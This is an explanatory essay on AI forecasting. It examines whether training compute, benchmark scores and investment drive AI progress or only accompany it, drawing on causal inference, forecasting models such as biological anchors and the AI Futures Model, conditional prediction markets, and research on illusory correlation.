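# Indicators and drivers in AI forecasting: whether compute, benchmarks and investment cause progress or only accompany it

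## What is the difference between an indicator and a driver, and when does it matter to a forecast?

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when. Nobody can measure progress directly, so forecasters track numbers such as the computing power used to train a model, the scores models reach on standard tests, and the money companies spend. Most of these numbers have risen together for years, which makes them useful for prediction but also makes it hard to tell which of them produce the progress.

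An *indicator* is a measured series that people use to judge or predict progress, whether or not it causes progress. A *driver* is a factor that would change the rate of progress if it changed while the other causes stayed the same. The same quantity can be both. If extra computing power makes models better, computing power is a driver, and a measure of it is also a sensible indicator.

### The series that forecasters use

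*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Investment* is the money that pays for it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, and calls this a bet that "computing power will remain important".

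*Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, as defined in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and earlier work. The name is a little misleading because the usual measurements also include gains from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and model design by training small models on every combination of the public methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute requirement 12-fold and better model design had cut it 3.7-fold.

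On the output side, the oldest series are *benchmark scores*, the share of a standard set of tasks that a model gets right. A single benchmark is useful for a few months or years, until the best models get nearly everything right. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Ho and colleagues, who describe the method, assume that model *m* scores σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) on benchmark *b*, where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b a slope and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then find the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation uses neither dates nor compute, so any link between the score and compute comes from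 the data. On the scale that Epoch AI publishes, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) about 158.6.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the *time horizon*. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% success. They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for the model o3 and found that the horizon of the most capable models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis based on 228 software tasks, estimates a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, an earlier model.

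*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a base model, the product of the first stage of training, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on *reinforcement learning* (RL), a later stage that rewards the model for successful outputs. Some developers quote *perplexity* instead, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki treats as equivalent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Laboratories rarely publish such figures, but OpenAI did so in November 2026 for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series within days in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

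### Why two series move together

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that a correlation always has a causal source. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a version in which, if two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A)P(B), then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier third factor causes both.

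All three explanations are plausible for compute and capability. More compute may train better models. Better models may also attract customers and investors, who pay for more compute. Or growing investment may pay for large computer clusters and, separately, for researchers whose ideas make models better. All three could be true at once, and the correlation alone wouldn't show how much each contributes.

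A *common cause* is a third factor that moves two series together although neither affects the other. It can be recognised because the correlation between its effects disappears among cases where the common cause takes the same value, which Reichenbach called screening off. The output measures used in AI forecasting are a good candidate for sharing a common cause. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Presumably this is because both measures reflect what the models can do, and perhaps some shared quirks of the tests, rather than because one causes the other.

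Reichenbach's scheme has trouble with series that rise over time. The encyclopedia entry uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen for centuries and so correlate, though no causal story connects them. Statisticians have known about the problem since 1926, when Udny Yule reported a correlation of about 0.95 between the share of marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate. Wu, You and Zou (2016) return to Yule's data in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, after simulating pairs of unrelated series, each with its own steady upward trend, and regressing one on the other. With only 50 observations, they found a significant relationship in practically all of 10,000 trials. When they added time as a second explanatory variable, false findings fell to about 5%, the rate the test allows by design.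 If deviations from the trend also persist from one period to the next, adding time is not enough, and the analyst has to correct for the persistence too.

The effect is also very common outside simulations. *No evidence for an association between gender equality and pathogen prevalence* (2022) compares one trending social series with 52,075 others. More than 82% of the real-world series correlated significantly with it, as did more than 77% of the randomly generated ones. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attributes the problem to the simplicity of the curves. Over a short interval, a straight line, a parabola and an exponential all look correlated with each other, so a high correlation is weak evidence of a link between two smooth curves and much stronger evidence between two jagged ones. This is a problem for AI forecasting because most of its series are short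 and smooth.

Selecting which models enter the data can also create a correlation. Suppose testers run many benchmarks only on models that used a lot of compute or have an unusually clever design. Every tested model that used little compute will then have a clever design, so compute and clever design will be negatively correlated among tested models even if they are unrelated across all models. Causal theorists call the selecting variable, here whether a model gets tested, a *collider* because two other variables affect it. Ho and colleagues leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which is roughly this kind of selection, but their results hardly changed when they varied the cut-off.

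### Observing and intervening

A falling barometer often precedes a storm but doesn't cause it. A drop in air pressure causes both. The example is common in the literature because it shows the difference between observing a variable and setting it.

The notation for this distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when we observe that X has the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when an *intervention* sets X to x from outside. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) explains that the first expression describes the members of a population who happen to have X = x, while the second describes the whole population if everyone's X were fixed at x.

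Some invented figures show how much seeing a barometer fall can differ from forcing it down. Suppose air pressure drops on 10% of days. On those days the barometer falls with probability 90% and a storm follows with probability 60%. On all other days the barometer falls 5% of the time, through some fault, and storms come 5% of the time. The barometer then falls on 13.5% of days, and it falls and a storm follows on 5.6% of days, so a person who sees it fall should expect a storm with probability 5.6/13.5, or about 42%. A person who forces the needle down by hand should expect a storm with probability 10.5%, which is the overall rate of storms and the same as if nobody had touched the needle.

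The calculation behind the last step is general. Writing *a* for pressure, *b* for barometer and *s* for storm, the causal structure gives

P(a, b, s) = P(a) · P(b | a) · P(s | a).

An intervention on the barometer cuts the link from pressure to barometer, so the term P(b | a) drops out and P(a) · P(s | a) remains. Summing over the two states of the pressure gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) explains this rule using a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, unless they have just turned it on themselves.

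In this notation, X can serve as an indicator of progress if P(progress | X) varies with X, but it is a driver only if P(progress | do(X)) varies with X. For example, a high benchmark score is good evidence of an able model, but a developer who trained a model on the benchmark's own questions would raise its score and leave its ability mostly unchanged.

### Three kinds of forecast question

Whether the distinction matters depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Often the question is what will happen if things go on as they are. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is work of this kind. It fits several candidate curves to past values of four capability measures and compares how well each curve predicts values left out of the fit. The date is the only explanatory variable in these models, which is reasonable for this purpose. Druzdzel and Simon write in *Causality in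 Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) that causality is "technically not useful" when the sole aim is to predict one thing from evidence about another.

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which tests a causal theory, from predictive modelling, which aims at accurate values for new cases. She argues that researchers routinely assume that success at one brings success at the other. An explanatory model needs the causes specified in the theory, while a predictive model needs variables that are well measured, closely associated with the outcome and known when the forecast is due. For example, oil prices help to explain airfares, but a forecaster cannot use this month's oil price to predict this month's fares in advance, because it is not yet known.

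Shmueli also explains why a causally wrong model can predict better than a right one. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the irreducible noise in the outcome, the squared bias of the model and the variance that comes from estimating it on limited data. An explanatory modeller tries mainly to remove the bias, while a forecaster wants to reduce the total and may do so by leaving out a real cause whose effect is hard to estimate from the available data. AI forecasters have only a few dozen frontier models to learn from, so drawing a straight line through capability scores may be a sound choice.

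That defence no longer holds when the question is what will happen if a condition changes, for example if electricity runs short or a new training method arrives. Ho and colleagues, who extrapolate their own capability trend three years ahead, warn that the method "doesn't account for the drivers of the trend". They also show that the same extrapolation from September 2024 would have been too low a year later, probably because developers had begun to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The error was small, even though Ho and colleagues picked the worst starting date they could find.

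Causal relations are useful in forecasting because they tend to hold when other things change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) make this precise in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Given all the direct causes of an outcome Y, the distribution of Y stays the same in every environment and under every intervention that doesn't act on Y itself. Predictions from other variables don't have this guarantee.

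If we move the invented barometer to a stormier region, where pressure drops on 30% of days instead of 10%, and nothing else changes, the chance of a storm after a pressure drop is still 60%. But the chance of a storm after a barometer fall rises from 42% to 54%, because a smaller share of the falls are false alarms. The barometer remains useful in the new region, but a forecaster who used the old figure would underestimate the chance of a storm. If people there also tampered with barometers, the old figure would be even less reliable. So a correlate fails only under changes that affect the links between it and the outcome.

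The relation between pretraining loss and capability has already changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning (RL), which pretraining loss does not measure. A forecaster who had learned the relation between loss and capability from models trained with little RL would have expected no gain.

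The result of Peters and colleagues depends on conditions that matter for AI. The set of direct causes must be complete, since leaving one out can destroy the stability. Their main analysis also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences the outcome, and it excludes feedback loops that run through the outcome. AI progress may well contain such a loop, if capable models help researchers build more capable ones. The method also needs data from more than one environment. If all the observations come from a single unchanged setting, many different sets of variables can pass the test, and we can't tell from the data which one is causal.

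The reason a condition changed also matters. If compute growth slows because a power grid has reached its limit, the slowdown is close to an intervention, and a forecaster should expect less progress only to the extent that compute drives it. If growth slows because developers have noticed that larger models are improving less than expected, the slowdown is evidence about capability, and a forecaster should lower expectations even if they think compute has no effect on progress.

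A forecast of a policy's effects has to estimate P(Y | do(X)). Druzdzel and Simon give the example of a ban on high-cholesterol products, justified by an observed association between cholesterol and heart disease. Without knowing the causal chain from diet to blood to heart, a forecaster can predict how the ban would change what people eat, but not how many would fall ill. A model of the separate mechanisms makes the forecast manageable. In their example of a seat belt law, the analyst changes the equation for deaths per accident and leaves the equations for drunk driving and the number of accidents unchanged.

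Policies add another complication because people respond to them. Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Lorica, reporting Kaplan's reply, notes that such a limit would give laboratories a reason to get more out of RL. The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law describe related problems in economics.

### The same past, three different futures

An example with invented figures shows how much a forecast can depend on a causal question that past data leave open. Suppose that the capability of the best AI models has risen by 12 points a year for a decade, on an agreed scale, while training compute has grown at a constant rate. One analyst attributes all 12 points to compute. Another attributes 6 to compute and the rest to better methods and data. A third thinks compute contributes nothing and merely grows alongside capability. Then the growth rate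 of compute halves for outside reasons, and everything else continues as before.

| Points a year credited to compute | Points a year from everything else | Fitted past rate | Forecast if compute growth continues | Forecast if compute growth halves | Total gain over three years at the halved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 27 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

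If compute causes *s* of the 12 points and keeps a fraction *f* of its old growth, the forecast is (12 − *s*) + *f*·*s*. When *f* = 1, *s* cancels and all three analysts predict 12, so they could compare forecasts for years without discovering that they disagree about *s*. When *f* = ½, the forecast is 12 − *s*/2, and the highest of the three forecasts is twice the lowest.

Better analysis of the same decade's data would not show how much of the progress came from compute. Suppose an analyst fits capability = constant + β × log(compute) + δ × time. If log(compute) rises by a fixed amount *g* each year, capability rises by βg + δ, and the analyst can learn from the data only that this sum is 12. Any β and δ that give this sum fit perfectly. Adding time to the regression, as Wu and colleagues do, does not help, because log(compute) and time are here the same variable in different units. Shmueli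 notes that this condition, *multicollinearity*, ruins attempts to isolate one variable's contribution but does not harm the predictions. Real compute growth is not perfectly steady, so real data contain a little more information than this. But Ho and colleagues report that training compute and algorithmic innovation go together so closely that it is hard to divide the credit between them, and they had to compare models built on the same recipe to get any estimate.

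The example also makes the simplifying assumption that everything else carries on when compute growth slows. Researchers need compute to try out new methods, so some of the other progress may depend on compute as well. Suppose that, for the analyst who credits compute with 6 points, half of the other 6 come from methods whose discovery keeps pace with compute growth. Halving that growth then leaves 3 + 1.5 + 3, or 7.5 points a year instead of 9. The definition of a driver gives 9 because it isolates compute by holding the other causes fixed. A policymaker would want the 7.5, since that is what would actually happen. There may also be *scale-dependent innovations*, methods whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute. Where these matter, the gain comes from method and compute jointly, and there is no single correct way to divide the points between them.

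A period in which compute and the other suspected causes stopped moving together could help distinguish between the three analysts' views. A researcher can separate the causes deliberately by training models that differ only in compute. An outside event may also separate them by changing one suspected cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as when a factory fire cuts the supply of chips. Such an event is called a *natural experiment*.

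## Do AI forecasters treat indicators as drivers?

Prominent AI forecasters rarely say that an indicator causes progress just because the two have risen together. Some only extrapolate a trend and make no causal claim. Others build an explicit causal model. A third group falls between these, calling compute, data or algorithms "drivers" without estimating how much each contributes.

The word "driver" proves little by itself, because people use it loosely. Four habits are better signs of confusion:

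- The forecaster uses an indicator to answer a "what if" question without a causal argument, for example by reading the effect of a chip shortage off a graph of compute against benchmark scores.
- The forecaster recommends pushing or capping a series because it correlates with progress.
- The forecaster ignores common causes, such as rising investment.
- The forecaster counts several correlated series as independent confirmation. Three benchmarks that rise together because they test the same models are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

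### Forecasts that only extrapolate

The simplest forecasts extend a past trend. METR's original projection of the time horizon used the date as its only explanatory variable. Bengio and colleagues do the same for a stricter measure, the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. They estimate this length at 30 minutes, doubling every seven months, so it would reach several days by 2030 if the trend continued. They also warn that the test tasks lack "messy" features of real work, such as incomplete information, and that developers may need innovations to make AI reliable on long tasks.

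METR's extrapolation includes no causes, so METR has not mistaken an indicator for a driver. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists what the extrapolation leaves out: AI's own contribution to research, changes in the growth of compute or of the human workforce, and the possibility that doublings become easier or harder as tasks get longer. Anyone who uses the trend to predict the effect of a chip shortage has to add their own causal claim. Some readers have misinterpreted the measure, and the researcher Thomas Kwa responds to those misinterpretations in a January 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*.

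Some forecasters extrapolate revenue instead. The AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but says that revenue trends "change all the time" and that it would rather predict the underlying drivers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, uses the revenue trend as a rough check on the main model, though he trusts it less. This check is weaker than one from an unrelated method, because revenue and the time horizon both depend on how capable the models are.

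### Inputs that forecasters call drivers

In a section headed "Drivers of progress", Bengio and colleagues write that frontier AI progress is "driven by three inputs": compute, algorithmic advances and data. They support this causal claim by explaining that more compute lets developers train larger models on larger datasets and improve a model's answers after training. As evidence that algorithms matter separately, they point out that GPT-5 does better than GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

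They report that training compute has grown about fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold and dataset size 2.5-fold, but they don't estimate how much each input contributes to progress. A growth rate shows how fast an input has increased, not what would happen to capability if that growth stopped. The inputs also overlap, since training on more data takes more compute and measured algorithmic progress includes better data. Treating the three figures as separate contributions would count some of the same progress twice.

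Bengio and colleagues write that if AI investments failed to pay off, compute growth would slow and capability gains would "depend more heavily on algorithmic progress". They tacitly assume that algorithmic progress would continue at about its old pace. Yet they also report that research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute spending, so a cut in that spending could slow algorithmic progress too. Their argument is causal, so this is not a clear case of treating an indicator as a driver, but they omit a causal link that could change their conclusion.

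However, they call estimates of algorithmic efficiency highly uncertain and say researchers cannot reliably predict at what point returns to larger inputs will diminish. They also present four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to dramatic acceleration, and consider all four plausible.

In early 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd gave a more detailed account that named four drivers: larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, longer thinking time, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model work through multi-step tasks. Todd described growth in compute and the research workforce as underlying all four. Some of the evidence is correlational, such as the steady gain on many benchmarks that has accompanied each tenfold increase in training compute. But Todd also explained how training turns compute into better predictions, and cited a case where OpenAI trained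 a coding model with 100,000 times more compute and it solved harder problems.

Todd then uses this account to predict what will happen if investment and the research workforce grow more slowly. Neither can keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030, so Todd expects progress will probably slow around then unless AI has already begun to accelerate research. Todd is making a causal argument and states the mechanism but, like Bengio and colleagues, does not say how much of past progress each driver produced. Three of the four drivers also use a lot of compute, so they are hardly independent.

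### Models with the causes written out

The best-known early model of this kind is the "biological anchors" report by Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to the AI Futures Project, Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system. She then forecast when developers would have that much, converting algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of extra compute, and arrived at a median date of 2050. In simplified form, the forecast is the first year in which

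C(t) × A(t) ≥ R,

where C is the training compute available, A is the efficiency gained from better algorithms and R is the requirement. The product C × A is known as *effective compute*.

In its summary of the report, Epoch AI describes compute both as "a key bottleneck" and as a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. The first description treats compute as a driver and the second as an indicator. Forecasters can use compute to date the arrival only if developers have everything else they need by the time they have enough compute, which the model assumes.

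Holden Karnofsky, who defends the method, concedes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that it needs "a fairly large number of assumptions and uncertain estimates". In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he values it for setting limits on the date rather than predicting it exactly. He also argues, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that Eliezer Yudkowsky mostly attacked assumptions that the report explicitly does not make. The forecast date now looks about twenty years too late, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses, but a model based on the right driver can still give the wrong date.

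The AI Futures Project goes further by modelling a feedback loop. Human and AI programmers use compute to run experiments, whose value depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting them. This research raises software efficiency, which multiplies training compute to give effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more of the coding and improves its research taste, which speeds up research further. The growth of compute and of the human workforce are inputs to the model that the loop does not affect.

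The time horizon has no causal role in this loop. The group uses it as a measure, extrapolating METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff. An error in this measure can still change the forecast substantially. Kwa found that the parameter for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could shift this milestone from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

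The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Its forecasters then adjust the model's results by judgment. Eli Lifland, for example, moved his median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and possible data shortages. The model assumes that progress in data is proportional to algorithmic progress, so it cannot by itself show what a data shortage would do.

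The group's forecast depends heavily on which causes its model includes. Its previous model, from April 2025, treated labour as the only input to software progress. Adding the compute used in experiments delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year. Improving how the model handles AI's effect on research speed, including diminishing returns, added about two more years. The group says that such improvements to the model changed its views more than new data did.

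Kokotajlo also considered a common cause. The time horizon had been growing faster since 2024, which could mean that growth was becoming faster than exponential, as his group's theory predicts. But other benchmarks had also sped up, which the theory gave no reason to expect. He thought it more likely that companies had begun to scale up RL, which would raise all the scores at once, and that growth would slow again once RL made up most of training compute. He saw the speedup in other benchmarks as a reason to doubt the theory, whereas a forecaster who treated correlated series as independent confirmation would have seen it as further support.

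Kwa's own model, which METR published in February 2026, reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. It forecasts *f*, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. Its equations are

S′ = R · S^(1−β), where R = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ,

f = σ(v · [log(C · S) − log E]).

S is software efficiency and S′ its rate of increase. R is research output, L human labour and C compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Labour enters as L / (1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI handles, because people concentrate on the tasks AI cannot yet do. When AI handles half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when it handles 90%, ten times as much. The larger β is, the harder further software gains become to find as efficiency rises. Kwa leaves out time horizon as too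 poorly defined to determine how fast capability will grow.

| Quantity | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Fraction of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of that sum, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Rise in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | about 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
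| Growth of human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Growth of compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then gradually slower |

Kwa calls these values "educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. They determine how strongly compute drives research output in the model. At the middle of the ranges, the exponent is about 0.21 for human labour (α) and 0.69 for compute (ζ). With everything else fixed, halving compute would cut research output by 38%, and halving labour would cut it by 14%. Compute has the larger effect because Kwa chose a larger exponent for it. He doesn't estimate the exponents from a case in which compute changed and labour did not.

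The model also takes labour and compute as two separate series, although the same investors pay for both. Modelling a collapse in funding would mean lowering both by hand. Kwa says the model leaves out any feedback from the wider economy to AI progress.

With these assumptions, the model's median date for 99% automation falls in 2032. Kwa puts little weight on the exact year because he spent about 15 hours on the work. He also doubts that anyone could test the model on past data, because AI automated so little of the research before 2025. He concludes that the results of the AI Futures Model are "fairly robust to simplifications". That is a reasonable inference, but the two models' similar dates are not independent forecasts, since Kwa built his model from the AI Futures Model and borrowed some of his guesses from existing models.

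### How common is the confusion?

Outright confusion of indicators with drivers is uncommon in these texts. Bengio and colleagues, Todd, the AI Futures Project and Kwa all describe a mechanism by which compute improves AI, so none of them relies on correlation alone. A more common weakness is that they guess the strength of the causal links or leave it open. Some supposedly separate drivers also overlap, which is a milder form of double counting.

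AI forecasters who recommend limiting or increasing something because it correlates with progress are harder to find. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for limits based partly on pretraining loss is perhaps the nearest case. But a regulator can use a measure to decide when a limit applies without believing that the measure causes progress, just as a speed limit relies on speedometers.

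None of these authors has counted how often forecasters confuse indicators with drivers, and a few well-known texts cannot show how common the mistake is in the field. These texts are probably more careful than average, since their authors expected detailed criticism. A useful count would have to include news articles, investor presentations and short online predictions, with several readers applying the same criteria to each.

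### Conditional forecasts

Even careful forecasters can produce a number that others will misread as causal. This happens easily with conditional forecasts, such as the probability of reaching a given AI milestone within five years if governments cap training compute. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can produce such forecasts by refunding all bets if governments don't impose the cap. A second market can cover the case without a cap.

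The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), explains why the difference between the two prices need not be the effect of the policy. Suppose bettors think emissions are more likely to rise if a climate treaty becomes law. They may believe the treaty would backfire, but the prices would be the same if they believed that it would do nothing and that voters will demand it only if emissions have already risen and the climate has become frightening.

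A compute cap could work in the same way, because governments would be more likely to pass one if AI were advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose that bettors agree on these invented figures:

| | Rapid progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this situation | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that the cap passes | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone without a cap | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone with a cap | 60% | 10% |

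The cap makes the milestone less likely in both situations. But the cap passes mostly when progress is rapid, so the market price would be 48% with a cap and 36% without one. If governments imposed or rejected the cap regardless of how AI was progressing, the figures would be 30% and 44%. A policymaker who took the price difference as the effect of the cap would wrongly conclude that capping compute speeds up AI, even though the bettors are all correct.

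Dynomight considers several remedies. Asking about a policy adopted next month and an outcome two years later rules out the outcome causing the policy, but a hidden common cause can still affect both. Choosing the policy at random would solve the problem, but it would mean leaving some decisions to chance. A less drastic version is to promise that, say, one decision in twenty will be made by coin flip, and to cancel the bets on all the others.

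The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed using conditional markets to make decisions, a system he calls *futarchy*. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight argues that conditional prices can mislead even if everyone agrees in advance to choose the option with the higher price. Suppose there are markets on two coins. The organisers will flip the coin with the higher price, pay its bettors $1 if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is slightly better, but bettors should pay more for B. If traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and its buyers will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organisers will flip A and B's buyers will get their money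 back.

Hanson's first reply, *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, rejects the comparison between market prices and simple statistics because traders use what they know about causes when they bet. If they have the same information as the decision maker and reason about decisions in the same way, their prices will be the estimates the decision maker needs. This is correct under those conditions. In the compute-cap example, the two prices would match the causal figures if bettors already knew everything about the state of AI that could influence the vote, because they would then learn nothing new from the cap's passage.

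In a second reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin example produces badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to the decision maker acting on information that appears after traders have set a price. He quotes Dynomight's account of a real version of the experiment, in which traders bid coin B well above coin A. The prices were correct only by the time the market closed, after the organisers had revealed what kind of coin B was. Hanson thinks organisers can avoid the problem by announcing when the decision will happen and allowing people with inside information to trade. If the timing is uncertain, they can run a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

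Dynomight agrees that conditional markets are useful if people treat them like observational statistics, and Hanson agrees that naive readings can mislead. They differ mainly over how easily organisers can meet the conditions for a causal reading. Meeting them looks difficult for a compute cap because legislators might debate it for a year or more while companies release new models, so anyone betting early would face the sequence that Hanson warns about. Prices taken just before the vote would be more informative, if officials and AI company employees could trade. Hanson also suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that decision makers should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals they would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a policy, but estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

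## Why would experts mistake a correlate for a cause?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people judge whether two things go together and what they conclude about causes. Most of the people tested were students, but professionals working in their own field have made some of the same mistakes.

### Links that are not in the data

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws human figures and a psychologist looks for signs of the patient's personality in them. In 1967, Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing went with which traits. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91% of the clinicians said unusual eyes were a sign of suspiciousness, and 82% said a large head was a sign of intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such links.

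The Chapmans then showed students drawings paired at random with statements about the people who had supposedly drawn them, such as that the man was "suspicious of other people". The students still reported the same links as the clinicians. The Chapmans called this an *illusory correlation*, which means seeing a link between two things that are unrelated, or more weakly related than they seem. In 1969 they got the same result with the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Students again reported the signs that clinicians believed in, although those signs had no correlation with the diagnosis in the material the students saw.

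Training doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing links that aren't in the data. In 1976, Dowling and Graham paired ten statements about behaviour with the scales of a widely used personality questionnaire, so that no statement went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates saw links for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw links for nine.

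Expectations can distort people's judgment even when the data contain a strong correlation. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, gave people with no knowledge of handwriting analysis 40 handwriting samples, each with an invented personality profile. In one experiment, they paired the samples and profiles at random. In another, they built in nearly perfect correlations that either matched handwriting analysts' claims or reversed them. In both experiments, people's judgments leaned towards the analysts' claims, even after the researchers had allowed for the real correlations. King and Koehler attribute the bias to the words used to describe handwriting, since "small" sounds modest and "large" sounds egotistical. They also cite a review in which analysts agreed moderately well about what handwriting reveals (an average correlation of 0.42), and untrained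 judges agreed almost as well (0.30). Yet handwriting predicts personality too weakly to be useful, so experts can agree even when their judgments are not accurate.

One explanation is that people pay most attention to cases in which the supposed cause and the effect both occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that 24 of 40 new AI models used far more compute than their predecessors, and 12 of those 24 were much more capable. Of the other 16 models, 8 were much more capable. The chance of a large gain is 50% in both groups, so extra compute made no difference. But someone who mainly remembers the 12 models with both more compute and a large gain will think it did. Watts and colleagues point out that a correct judgment needs all four counts, including the cases in which neither the supposed cause nor the effect occurs.

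This error is less likely to affect AI forecasters who calculate their correlations, which are often real and strong. It is more likely to affect informal judgments, such as which past breakthroughs owed most to compute. The experiments also concern whether a link exists, and a person can correctly identify a link but be wrong about its cause.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, describe professionals who made this second kind of mistake. Instructors at a flight school had followed psychologists' advice to praise every well-executed manoeuvre. They noticed that pilots usually did worse on the attempt after praise and concluded that praise was harmful. The pattern was real, but a pilot's performance varies, so an exceptionally good attempt is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the instructor says. This is called *regression to the mean*. Kahneman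 and Tversky put the problem to psychology graduate students, and none suggested regression as the explanation, though all had studied it.

AI forecasters could easily repeat the instructors' mistake. If a company reorganises its research after an unusually disappointing model, its next model will probably look better even if the reorganisation achieved nothing.

### More series, more confidence

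Kahneman and Tversky also studied what makes people confident in a prediction by asking about 130 volunteers to predict college grades from pairs of aptitude tests. The volunteers learned that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that one pair was highly correlated and the other was uncorrelated. They were more confident when they used the correlated pair, whatever the scores were. But the uncorrelated pair predicts grades better, because two correlated tests largely measure the same thing. Kahneman and Tversky call this unjustified confidence the *illusion of validity*. It arises because people find consistent evidence convincing. For example, they predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C.

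A short calculation shows how little extra series can add. Suppose that *n* series each have a correlation *r* with the outcome, and that each pair of series has a correlation ρ. The best linear prediction from all of them then explains this share of the variation in the outcome:

R² = n·r² / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ).

If each series has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, one series explains 16% of the outcome's variance, and five uncorrelated series explain 5 × 16%, or 80%. But if the five series correlate with each other at 0.9, together they explain only 0.8/4.6, or 17.4%, as much as 1.09 uncorrelated series would. Adding more series of the same kind could never raise the figure above 0.16/0.9, or 17.8%.

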